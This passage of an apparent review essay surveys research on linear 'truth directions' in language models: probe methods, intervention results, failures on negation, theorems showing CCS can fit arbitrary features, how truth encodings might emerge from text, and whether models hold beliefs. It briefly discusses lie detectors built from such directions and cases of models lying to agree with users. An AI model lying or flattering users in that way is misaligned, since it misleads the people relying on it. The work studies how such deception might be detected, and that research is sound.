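(PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If true statements averaged 0.6 and false ones −0.4, and the intervention raised the false ones to 0.45, the score would be 0.85 / 1.0 = 0.85. A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The score for turning true statements into false ones works the same way in reverse.

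| Training text | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
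| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mass-mean directions changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers far more than the others did. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses a direction. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the number probes more accurate, but their effect on the model fell from 0.71 and 0.79 with "larger than" alone to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this. In the largest model, mass-mean probing lost most of its advantage in changing answers from true to false.

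The main result has held up in a replication. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention on the 13-billion-parameter model, using the direction from cities and their negations, and obtained 0.88 and 0.98. It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of probe across 48 combinations of model and dataset. The direction between the averages had the weakest causal effect of these, with little or no influence in most combinations.

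Puzzlingly, the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, better than logistic regression trained on true and false statements, although it generally classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and plausibility in the Spanish statements may explain this. If so, the test has a serious weakness, because a direction that only made a statement look more plausible could also change the model's label. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would help to separate truth from plausibility. The direction from cities and their negations probably doesn't represent plausibility alone, because plausibility partly cancels out in its training statements and the direction had a larger effect.

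### A second direction for negation

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures on negation by splitting truth into two directions. A general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". A second direction depends on the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. True affirmative statements lie at the same end of this direction as false negated ones. They found both directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families.

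Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computes the two directions from averages. Let t_A be the average true affirmative statement minus the average false one, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. Up to a choice of scale, the general direction t_G and the polarity direction t_P are

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2

t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

So a probe trained on affirmative statements learns t_A = t_G + t_P, while the direction it would need for negated statements is t_N = t_G − t_P. Multiplying out the projection of one onto the other gives

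t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the general part is longer than the polarity part, the result is positive and the affirmative probe tends to work on negations too. If the polarity part is longer, the result is negative and the probe tends to rank false negations above true ones. For example, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the result is 1 − 4 = −3. Vicidomini found a clear case of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The direction from affirmative statements ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time for affirmative facts but only 8% of the time for negated ones. The general direction ranked negated facts correctly 95% of the time.

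Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation associated with truth each direction explains at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth. Because the polarity part is larger in early layers, the formula above also explains why their early-layer probes reversed on negated statements.

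Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from the general direction. It detected simple lies with 95% accuracy. For more realistic lies, its accuracy was 82% according to the conference abstract, or 95% according to an online summary. In the *Trilemma* comparison, their method was one of the two whose directions most often changed a model's output. These results don't establish that the general direction is a single feature. Bürger accepted in the online discussion of *Truth is Universal* that it could be a combination of other features, and that only tests on many more kinds of text could give much confidence that it isn't.

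### Instructions and harder questions

Poulis and colleagues also varied the task, comparing activations from a bare statement with activations from the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained on the bare statements did much worse on the versions with the question. Changing the wording of the question made little difference, but leaving out "Answer:" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements. A direction found by probing bare statements may therefore not be the one that matters when the model is about to answer whether a statement is correct.

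Conversational format also affects how well probes generalize. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on statements or short conversations do very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie comes before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asks the model to think about truths and lies improves the results considerably. This makes sense if the model's activations at the final word, which the probe reads, don't retain its assessment of every earlier claim.

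Truth directions transfer well from arithmetic to geography. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple tasks about cities, on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. But it did much worse on sums with two steps, and even worse on sums with three.

Probe performance drops similarly on statements that require counting. Probes were almost perfect on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", perhaps because the model can simply check both. The score fell to about 0.8 with three cities and changed little with five. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists. Missing information in the model can't fully explain this, since a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82.

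It is still unclear what the failure means. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and they tested models of at most 9 billion parameters. If a model can count only by writing out the steps, it would not yet have determined whether the statement is true at the full stop, before it has written anything. The probe's weak result there would then be accurate, and the failure would reflect a limit on what the model can work out while reading, rather than on how it represents the truths it has recognized.

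### One direction or many

Several groups have found that a direction learned on one task does badly on others, and that training on many tasks together recovers much of the lost performance. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues trained probes on 11 models to tell right answers from wrong ones in several question-answering datasets. On the ranking measure, probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), also got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets.

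This does not establish that the model has a general truth feature. A model could have three unrelated truth directions, (1, 0, 0) for geography, (0, 1, 0) for arithmetic and (0, 0, 1) for fiction. A probe trained on all three subjects could learn their sum, (1, 1, 1), which separates true from false in each subject even though the model has no general truth feature.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical acts. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the kinds are so varied that "truth" may not be the right name for what they share. "I told the jury the correct information" counts as a positive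 example because the act is ethical, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story. A direction that covers all five kinds might represent something broader than truth, such as whether a sentence is acceptable.

The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lying. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked for false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as the lies. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on both kinds, which they take as evidence for a fully general direction. But a probe that succeeds on the second kind must group some true statements with ordinary falsehoods, so it can't encode factual truth in Marks and Tegmark's sense.

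Their work also casts doubt on a common argument for separate directions, which is that probes trained on different tasks are nearly at right angles. Suppose that activations vary only in their first coordinate. The arrows (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in very different directions, but they give every statement the same score, because the second coordinate never changes. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

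similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Some of this is expected, because a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too. But the comparison shows that a wide angle between two truth directions is weak evidence that they encode different things.

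Removing the general directions gives better evidence for specialized ones. Ying and colleagues found a direction that worked across all their datasets, deleted it from the activations, and repeated the process several times. They then did the same for directions that only some of the datasets shared. The remaining activations still contained directions that separated true from false in one domain but performed close to chance in the others. Vicidomini's results on Qwen2.5-1.5B support the same conclusion. On a small set of well-known facts, a single direction scored 0.94 on the ranking measure and a full probe scored 0.99. On a mixture of two very different datasets, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84, so the single direction missed much of what the activations contained.

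Finally, Ying and colleagues tested which directions affect a model's answers. They shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Shifting along the specialized directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Shifting along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, and Ying and colleagues suspect this happened because that direction mixed factual truth with agreeing with users. Both effects are small. Marks and Tegmark found much larger ones, but they asked a model to label statements as true or false, whereas these questions required it to recall an answer. A general truth direction could therefore strongly affect how a model labels statements while hardly affecting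 what it recalls.

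## The case that truth directions encode only a correlate of truth

The correlate reading can take three forms. A probe might create the distinction between true and false statements itself, from activations that don't represent it. The model might represent some other property that coincides with truth in the researchers' examples, such as how widely people accept a statement. Or the model might represent truth but classify statements as true or false by a cue, such as how closely they resemble the model's training text.

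Representing a cue for truth is easy to confuse with using that cue to judge truth, because both usually lead to the same classifications. A cashier and a watermark collector who sorted the same banknotes by watermark would make the same two piles. But the cashier is judging whether each note is genuine, while the collector cares only about the watermark, so if a note with a perfect watermark turned out to be forged, only the cashier would have made a mistake.

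### Whether the probe creates the distinction

The claim that the probe creates the distinction is the easiest to test, and it is mostly wrong. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. With the model's trained weights, all four scored 1.0. Vicidomini ran a permutation test on a small trained model, shuffling the labels to make them meaningless. The average score was 0.59 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.94 with the real ones. Training evidently gives a model something that separates these statements, though it may not be truth.

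*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a subtler problem, which is that a probe trained on labelled statements could turn information in the activations into correct verdicts that play no part in the model's own processing. Similarly, if someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices, a person who reverses his advice will make accurate forecasts, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions and he will not act on them. The paper therefore adopts three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are some evidence of use, since adding a truth direction changed how the model labelled statements.

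A probe may also combine separate directions into one that looks more general than any direction in the model, and Ying and colleagues suggest this may have happened with theirs. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further and rejects a universal truth signal, because its probes generally transferred poorly between tasks. On either view, the model still separates true from false statements within a subject, but it remains unclear what it is tracking when it does so.

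### Failures on negated statements

The best evidence that models track something other than truth comes from tests on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, small neural networks trained on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and scientific facts. They used LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Then they negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again.

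| Statements tested | Last layer (%) | Fourth from last (%) | Eighth from last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83 | 82 | 81 |
| Negated facts | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Negated facts, after training on other negations | 53 | 57 | 60 |
| Companies | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Negated companies | 56 | 46 | 43 |
| Negated companies, after training on other negations | 57 | 63 | 60 |

A probe that tracked truth would have scored about 82% on the negated facts. One unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because negation reverses every right answer. The actual scores fall between the two, so the probes responded somewhat to negation, but not nearly enough to track truth.

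The results after further training are a bigger problem for the other readings. These probes were trained on the original version of every negated fact, along with 550 labelled negations of company statements, and still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly different cases. But the 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, so a probe could reach a low training error while classifying them badly.

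The choice of activations may also have contributed. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, after initial tests showed little difference. Marks and Tegmark later found that activations over the last word sometimes grouped by word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. Levinstein and Herrmann also looked only at the last few layers, whereas later studies of factual statements have often found truth easiest to read around the middle layers.

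Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give confident outputs that add up to 1 across each contrast pair, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann paired statements with their negations and obtained low losses, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score CCS can get. The average outputs for statements without and with a negation were 0.97 and 0.04 in the last layer, and 0.99 and 0.01 in the fourth layer from the end, so these probes had learned to detect negation. In the eighth layer from the end, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60, so that probe had picked up some other feature, but it was no more accurate.

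The normalization step in CCS should have removed the difference between affirmative and negated statements. It may have failed because the probes in these results were not linear. Suppose that, after normalization, affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and have the same spread on each coordinate, so no linear probe can separate them. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every affirmative statement and −1 for every negated one, and a small neural network can learn a similar function. This is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy stayed low across the other settings tested. CCS also does not always fail on such pairs. Marks and Tegmark applied it to city statements and their negations, and in the larger models it transferred to other datasets about as well as the methods trained with labels.

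### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data could fully solve the problem, because the need for reliable labels excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of raising the minimum wage. Their examples of properties that could coincide with truth on the remaining statements fall into three groups:

- **Truth plus a further condition:** true and free of negation, true and written in the style of Wikipedia, true and easy to verify online, true and socially acceptable to say, or true and commonly believed.
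- **Truth or an alternative to it:** true or asserted in textbooks, true or believed by most Westerners, or true or ambiguous.
- **No mention of truth:** accepted by the scientific community, or believed by a particular person.

A direction for "true and commonly believed" would put obscure truths on the false side, while one for "true or asserted in textbooks" would put textbook errors on the true side. A test on well-known capital cities would not reveal either mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that labels a cow on a beach as a camel because it was trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand.

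Labelling mistakes can even favour a probe that tracks the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If it is labelled "true", a probe that tracks what is written in textbooks may score better on it than one that tracks truth.

Some of these properties are more serious rivals to truth than others. A model that represents "true and commonly believed" must be sensitive to truth in some way, so it comes fairly close to representing truth. Acceptance by the scientific community is a bigger problem for the view that truth directions encode beliefs, because a model could learn from text what scientists accept without having its own beliefs about whether they are right.

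### Why coherence does not single out truth

CCS avoids the need for labels by relying on coherence, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other properties are coherent in the same way. For any claim A, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Let x be a statement and let C be the claim that x is commonly believed. Replacing A with "x and C" gives

P(x and C) + P(not (x and C)) = 1

"x and C" is false exactly when at least one of its parts is false. So "not (x and C)" is equivalent to "not-x or not-C", and

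P(x and C) + P(not-x or not-C) = 1

A probe could therefore output the first probability for a statement and the second for its negation without any consistency loss. If x were true but little known, the outputs would be close to 0 and 1, and the probe would confidently give the wrong answer. The derivation works for any other property in place of C.

This probe has to treat the two members of a pair differently, though. If it tested both for being true and commonly believed, then for an obscure truth it would output 0 for the statement, which few people believe, and 0 for the negation, which is false. The two outputs don't add up to 1, so CCS would penalize them. Including obscure questions therefore gives some protection against "true and commonly believed". It gives less protection against "believed by most people", because when people have settled views on a question, most usually accept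 one answer and reject the other.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude more properties but would still not isolate truth. For example, the opinions of any perfectly consistent person would satisfy the axioms, however mistaken they were.

### The arbitrary-feature theorem

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule can be unrelated to the answer, such as assigning 1 to questions with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest. For any such h, some probe follows h on every question and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

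To prove it, let the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts be

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Substituting these into the two parts of the loss gives

consistency loss = (h(q) + 1 − h(q) − 1)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q))² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ with 1 − p⁻, which here gives

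(h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))) / 2 = h(q)

So the probe outputs "yes" exactly when h assigns 1. A real probe's sigmoid function never reaches 0 or 1, but it can get as close as we like.

A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. For any probe and any rule, we can replace each output with 1 minus that output wherever the two disagree. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer to match the rule. Their sum goes from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low, so the consistency loss is the same. The original confidence loss would change, because it is lower when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry, and the total loss then stays the same too.

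The theorems show that such probes are possible, but not that CCS will learn them. A linear probe can use only information encoded along some direction in the activations, and a model is unlikely to encode whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that what CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization method, none of which guarantees that it will find knowledge.

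A linear probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates can usually fit any set of answers to 1,000 training questions, which give 2,000 texts. But an arbitrary fit won't carry over to new questions. So a feature is a serious rival to truth only if the model represents it, and the most serious rivals are those it represents prominently.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the unsupervised methods learn. They mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and the first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The principal-component method and a clustering method mostly separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and many CCS runs did so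 perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews. The unsupervised methods found the added word instead because it was more prominent.

A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The question "What do you think?" came next, followed by one of the two answers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

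Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have found something simpler than a representation of Alice's beliefs, namely whether the answer repeats her word. If Alice says "positive", the "positive" answer repeats her word and the "negative" answer doesn't, and the reverse holds if she says "negative". A probe that detected only this match would therefore reproduce Alice's opinion exactly.

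A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. In a few examples, Alice classified texts by topic but deliberately misclassified those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate, and the instruction-tuned T5 did not show the effect. The directions found in the affected runs may still track truth, because the final text reported what Alice says. If she always answers wrongly about companies, the sentence reporting a wrong answer is arguably the true one.

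Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs would also be largely coherent, so more coherence tests might not exclude them.

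These experiments are much stronger evidence against CCS than against truth directions in general, because the probes trained on labelled data recovered the right answers from the same activations.

### How a truth direction could arise from text

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain why a model trained only to predict text might separate true statements from false ones. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

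They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles with labelled events. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is limited because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether its statements are true. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" would count as certain-false even if the sentence were true.

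To study the effect in isolation, they trained small models on artificial sequences consisting of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example would be "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", where each attribute is the country's capital. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. The first pair therefore tells the model whether to rely on its memory when predicting the second attribute. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true reduces the average prediction loss by

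−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

Using base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A model with one layer can detect a false pair by cancellation. In simplified form, it adds the attribute it has memorized for the subject and subtracts the attribute it reads. It also adds the subject that belongs with that attribute and subtracts the subject it reads. For "France, Paris" this gives

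Paris − Paris + France − France = 0

while for "France, Rome" it gives

Paris − Rome + Italy − France

With one coordinate per word, the second result has length √4 = 2. If both activations also contain a fixed component of size 1 on another coordinate, their total lengths are 1 for the true pair and √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, for the false one. The model then divides each activation by its length, a step called layer normalization. The fixed component stays at 1 for the true pair but shrinks to 1/2.24, or about 0.45, for the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The division also makes the model's predictions from memory less confident after a false pair, which lowers its prediction loss.

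Before the normalization, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score therefore has the same total for the two true pairs as for the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

In the main experiment with a fully trainable model, 99% of sequences were true. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the memorized attribute after a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order in small models trained on pairs of English sentences.

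Larger models trained on ordinary text partly fit this account. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable when a factual statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Adding the mass-mean direction tended to raise that probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public training checkpoints, memorization rose sharply first and the truth signal grew more slowly, but the two phases overlapped. The researchers found no evidence that layer normalization created the separation in Pythia, so the mechanism is probably different in that model.

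### Whether this origin supports the correlate reading

In the artificial data, a "true" attribute is just the one that usually accompanies its subject. If the training data had consistently paired France with Lyon, the model would have memorized Lyon and put "France, Paris" on the false side. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) makes the general point that the training objective does not inherently favour truth, which fits the finding that models repeat common human falsehoods. This seems to favour the correlate reading, since the direction would follow frequency rather than truth wherever the two differed.

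But how a state arises doesn't settle what it represents. People learn many facts through repetition, and a child who learns geography from a faulty atlas has false beliefs about geography, not true beliefs about the atlas. Harding's condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong allows for such mistakes. The small model compares a statement with what it has memorized and uses the result in its next prediction. A model might check a statement against its beliefs, or register that a statement looks wrong, in roughly the same way. So the account explains how a real but fallible representation of truth could arise from correlations in text.

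It also introduces another rival explanation, that the direction might encode the reliability of the whole text. In the artificial data, the two pairs in a sequence are either both correct or both random, so a direction that encoded whether the text is reliable would give the same results as one that encoded whether a statement is true. Distinguishing the two would require texts that mix true and false statements.

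The idea that models judge truth by a cue has more direct support in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). It reports that, across several models, datasets and probing methods, the separation between true and false statements deteriorated after superficial changes to how the statements were presented, even when the model usually answered the corresponding questions correctly. The paper concludes that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to judge whether a statement is true. People similarly rate statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true. If the paper's conclusion is right, truth directions are less reliable than they look, but they could still encode beliefs or seemings, because a model could form either on the basis of resemblance.

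### Larger models and negated training data

Bao and colleagues argue that the failures on negation came from the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, any ranking score above 0.5 counted as a success, even if the probe did barely better than guessing.

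Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites, which is a stronger answer to the claim that models track only how closely words are associated. With city statements, the gain was mainly on other negated statements, as one would expect if the probe had simply learned to handle "not". But with number statements, the gain extended to datasets that look nothing like the training data, which is harder to explain that way. They also controlled for how likely the text is, which makes plausibility a poor explanation of the results.

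Together, these findings are strong evidence that truth directions don't encode a property that stays the same when a statement is negated, such as the association between Paris and France, but they give little evidence against properties that reverse with negation, as truth does. Scientists who accept that Paris is in France reject the claim that it isn't, so training on both statements won't separate truth from scientific acceptance. Nor will it separate truth from being widely believed or believed by educated people.

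Some of these alternatives are less plausible than others. Few texts state that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four, so a direction that works on such comparisons probably doesn't record which sentences appear in textbooks. It could still record what an educated person would accept. Common misconceptions can help separate popular belief from expert opinion, because most people accept them and experts don't. Separating expert opinion from truth is much harder, because it would take a true statement that experts reject. Researchers could not confidently label such a statement as true, and a model trained on human writing would be unlikely to have learned it.

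## The case that truth directions encode beliefs

A truth direction that closely followed expert opinion could still encode beliefs, since people also get most of their beliefs about science and history from experts. Whether it does depends on how the model uses the signal. If a model tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to work out what to write, the tags play much the same role as beliefs do in people. A driver who believes that a bridge is closed and wants to cross the river heads for the next bridge, and the belief helps to explain the detour. A tag that a model used in a similar way would help to explain what the model writes, and we would gain little by refusing to call it a belief.

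### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, so a representation can be more or less belief-like.

Accuracy means that the verdicts a probe reads off the activations are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs are supposed to explain success. If a model did well while its supposed beliefs were mostly false, something else would have to explain its performance. They considered requiring only that the verdicts be reasonable given the training data, which would better suit a model trained on lies. But it is hard to work out which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe. They limit the criterion to questions where true beliefs are expected,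 just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy.

Truth directions do well on this criterion, at least for simple facts. They do less well on longer sums and on counting, but this may only reflect limits on what the model can compute as it processes the text.

Coherence requires a probe's verdicts to be consistent with one another and to stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. The same probe should also work on sentences containing "not", "and" or "or". Without some coherence, we couldn't say what the model believes. If a probe classified "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false, we couldn't tell which number the model believes is larger. The results are mixed. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements prevents many failures, but superficial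 changes in presentation can still cause others.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the activations works for every subject. A direction that was the same for cities and numbers, but with its true and false ends swapped, would not qualify. The reason for requiring uniformity is largely practical. Researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, so they need a probe that carries over from questions they can. Truth directions probably do worst on this criterion, since probes trained on one task often fail on others. But uniformity is the criterion that matters least to whether the model has beliefs. A person whose brain stored beliefs about geography and arithmetic in different ways would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal, although it would then have no single representation of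 truth. They add that better methods could make such a model easier to read, for example if researchers learned to predict which layer to examine for each kind of sentence.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as it would rely on a belief. This reflects the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. Use is hard to test because a model's actions also depend on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same belief and give opposite answers. To avoid this problem, researchers give the model a simple task, such as labelling statements, and then change the representation. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments this reversed many of the labels, but later work found weaker effects in other models and very small ones when the model had to recall an answer. Someone who believes that Lyon is in France relies on that belief both to label statements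 and to book a train. Nobody has shown that models use a truth direction across such different tasks.

### When an accurate verdict is not the model's own

Harding's conditions for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) overlap with these criteria. Information corresponds to accuracy. Her use condition is easier to test because she was concerned with grammar, where the model's task is clear. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are" as the next word, whereas a belief doesn't lead to a single prediction like this.

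Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes to require that misrepresentation be possible, since anything that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one. Harding includes this condition because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

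A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that a direction encodes the model's beliefs. Suppose the uncle who is always wrong about share prices predicts that airline shares will rise and buys some. His niece, who knows his record, correctly forecasts that they will fall, which is the opposite of what he believes. A probe could be accurate in the same way, since changing the sign of the direction reverses its output.

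An intervention can reveal the difference. If someone pushed the uncle's mental state towards the end that his niece reads as "will rise", he would become more confident that the shares will fall, so he would sell. If that end encoded his belief that the shares will rise, he would buy instead. So it matters that Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed the output in the right direction.

Coherence also offers some protection. Suppose the uncle predicts that airline shares will rise and bank shares won't, and the opposite happens. If he is consistent, he also correctly denies that both will rise. If his niece reverses that opinion too, she must forecast that both will rise, which contradicts her forecast that airline shares won't. Nobody with consistent opinions can be wrong about everything, so a probe that merely reverses such opinions will fail on some statements joined with "and".

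### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

Some critics think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs, whatever a probe finds inside it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model only predicts which words are likely to come next. When we ask it to complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are asking which words tend to follow these in human text. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about twinkling, and Shanahan thinks that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" likewise differs from knowing which country is there. On this view, the mechanisms a model uses to predict words can't in themselves be sensitive to whether those words are true.

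That last claim doesn't follow, because a system's objective doesn't determine how the system meets it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet people track the truth on many subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could similarly track truth to predict text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models are a simple example, since they began to separate true sequences from false ones at about the time they began to use the difference in their predictions.

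This reply does not address Shanahan's other argument, that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. A bare model has no access to anything outside its text. Shanahan allowed that a larger system built around a model might qualify, but thought that the simple chatbots of the time did not. The case for larger systems is now much stronger. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a program, test it and revise their plans when something fails. But most experiments on truth directions use a model that reads isolated sentences and cannot check them. If belief requires the ability to check, researchers should look for truth directions in agents while they carry out tasks.

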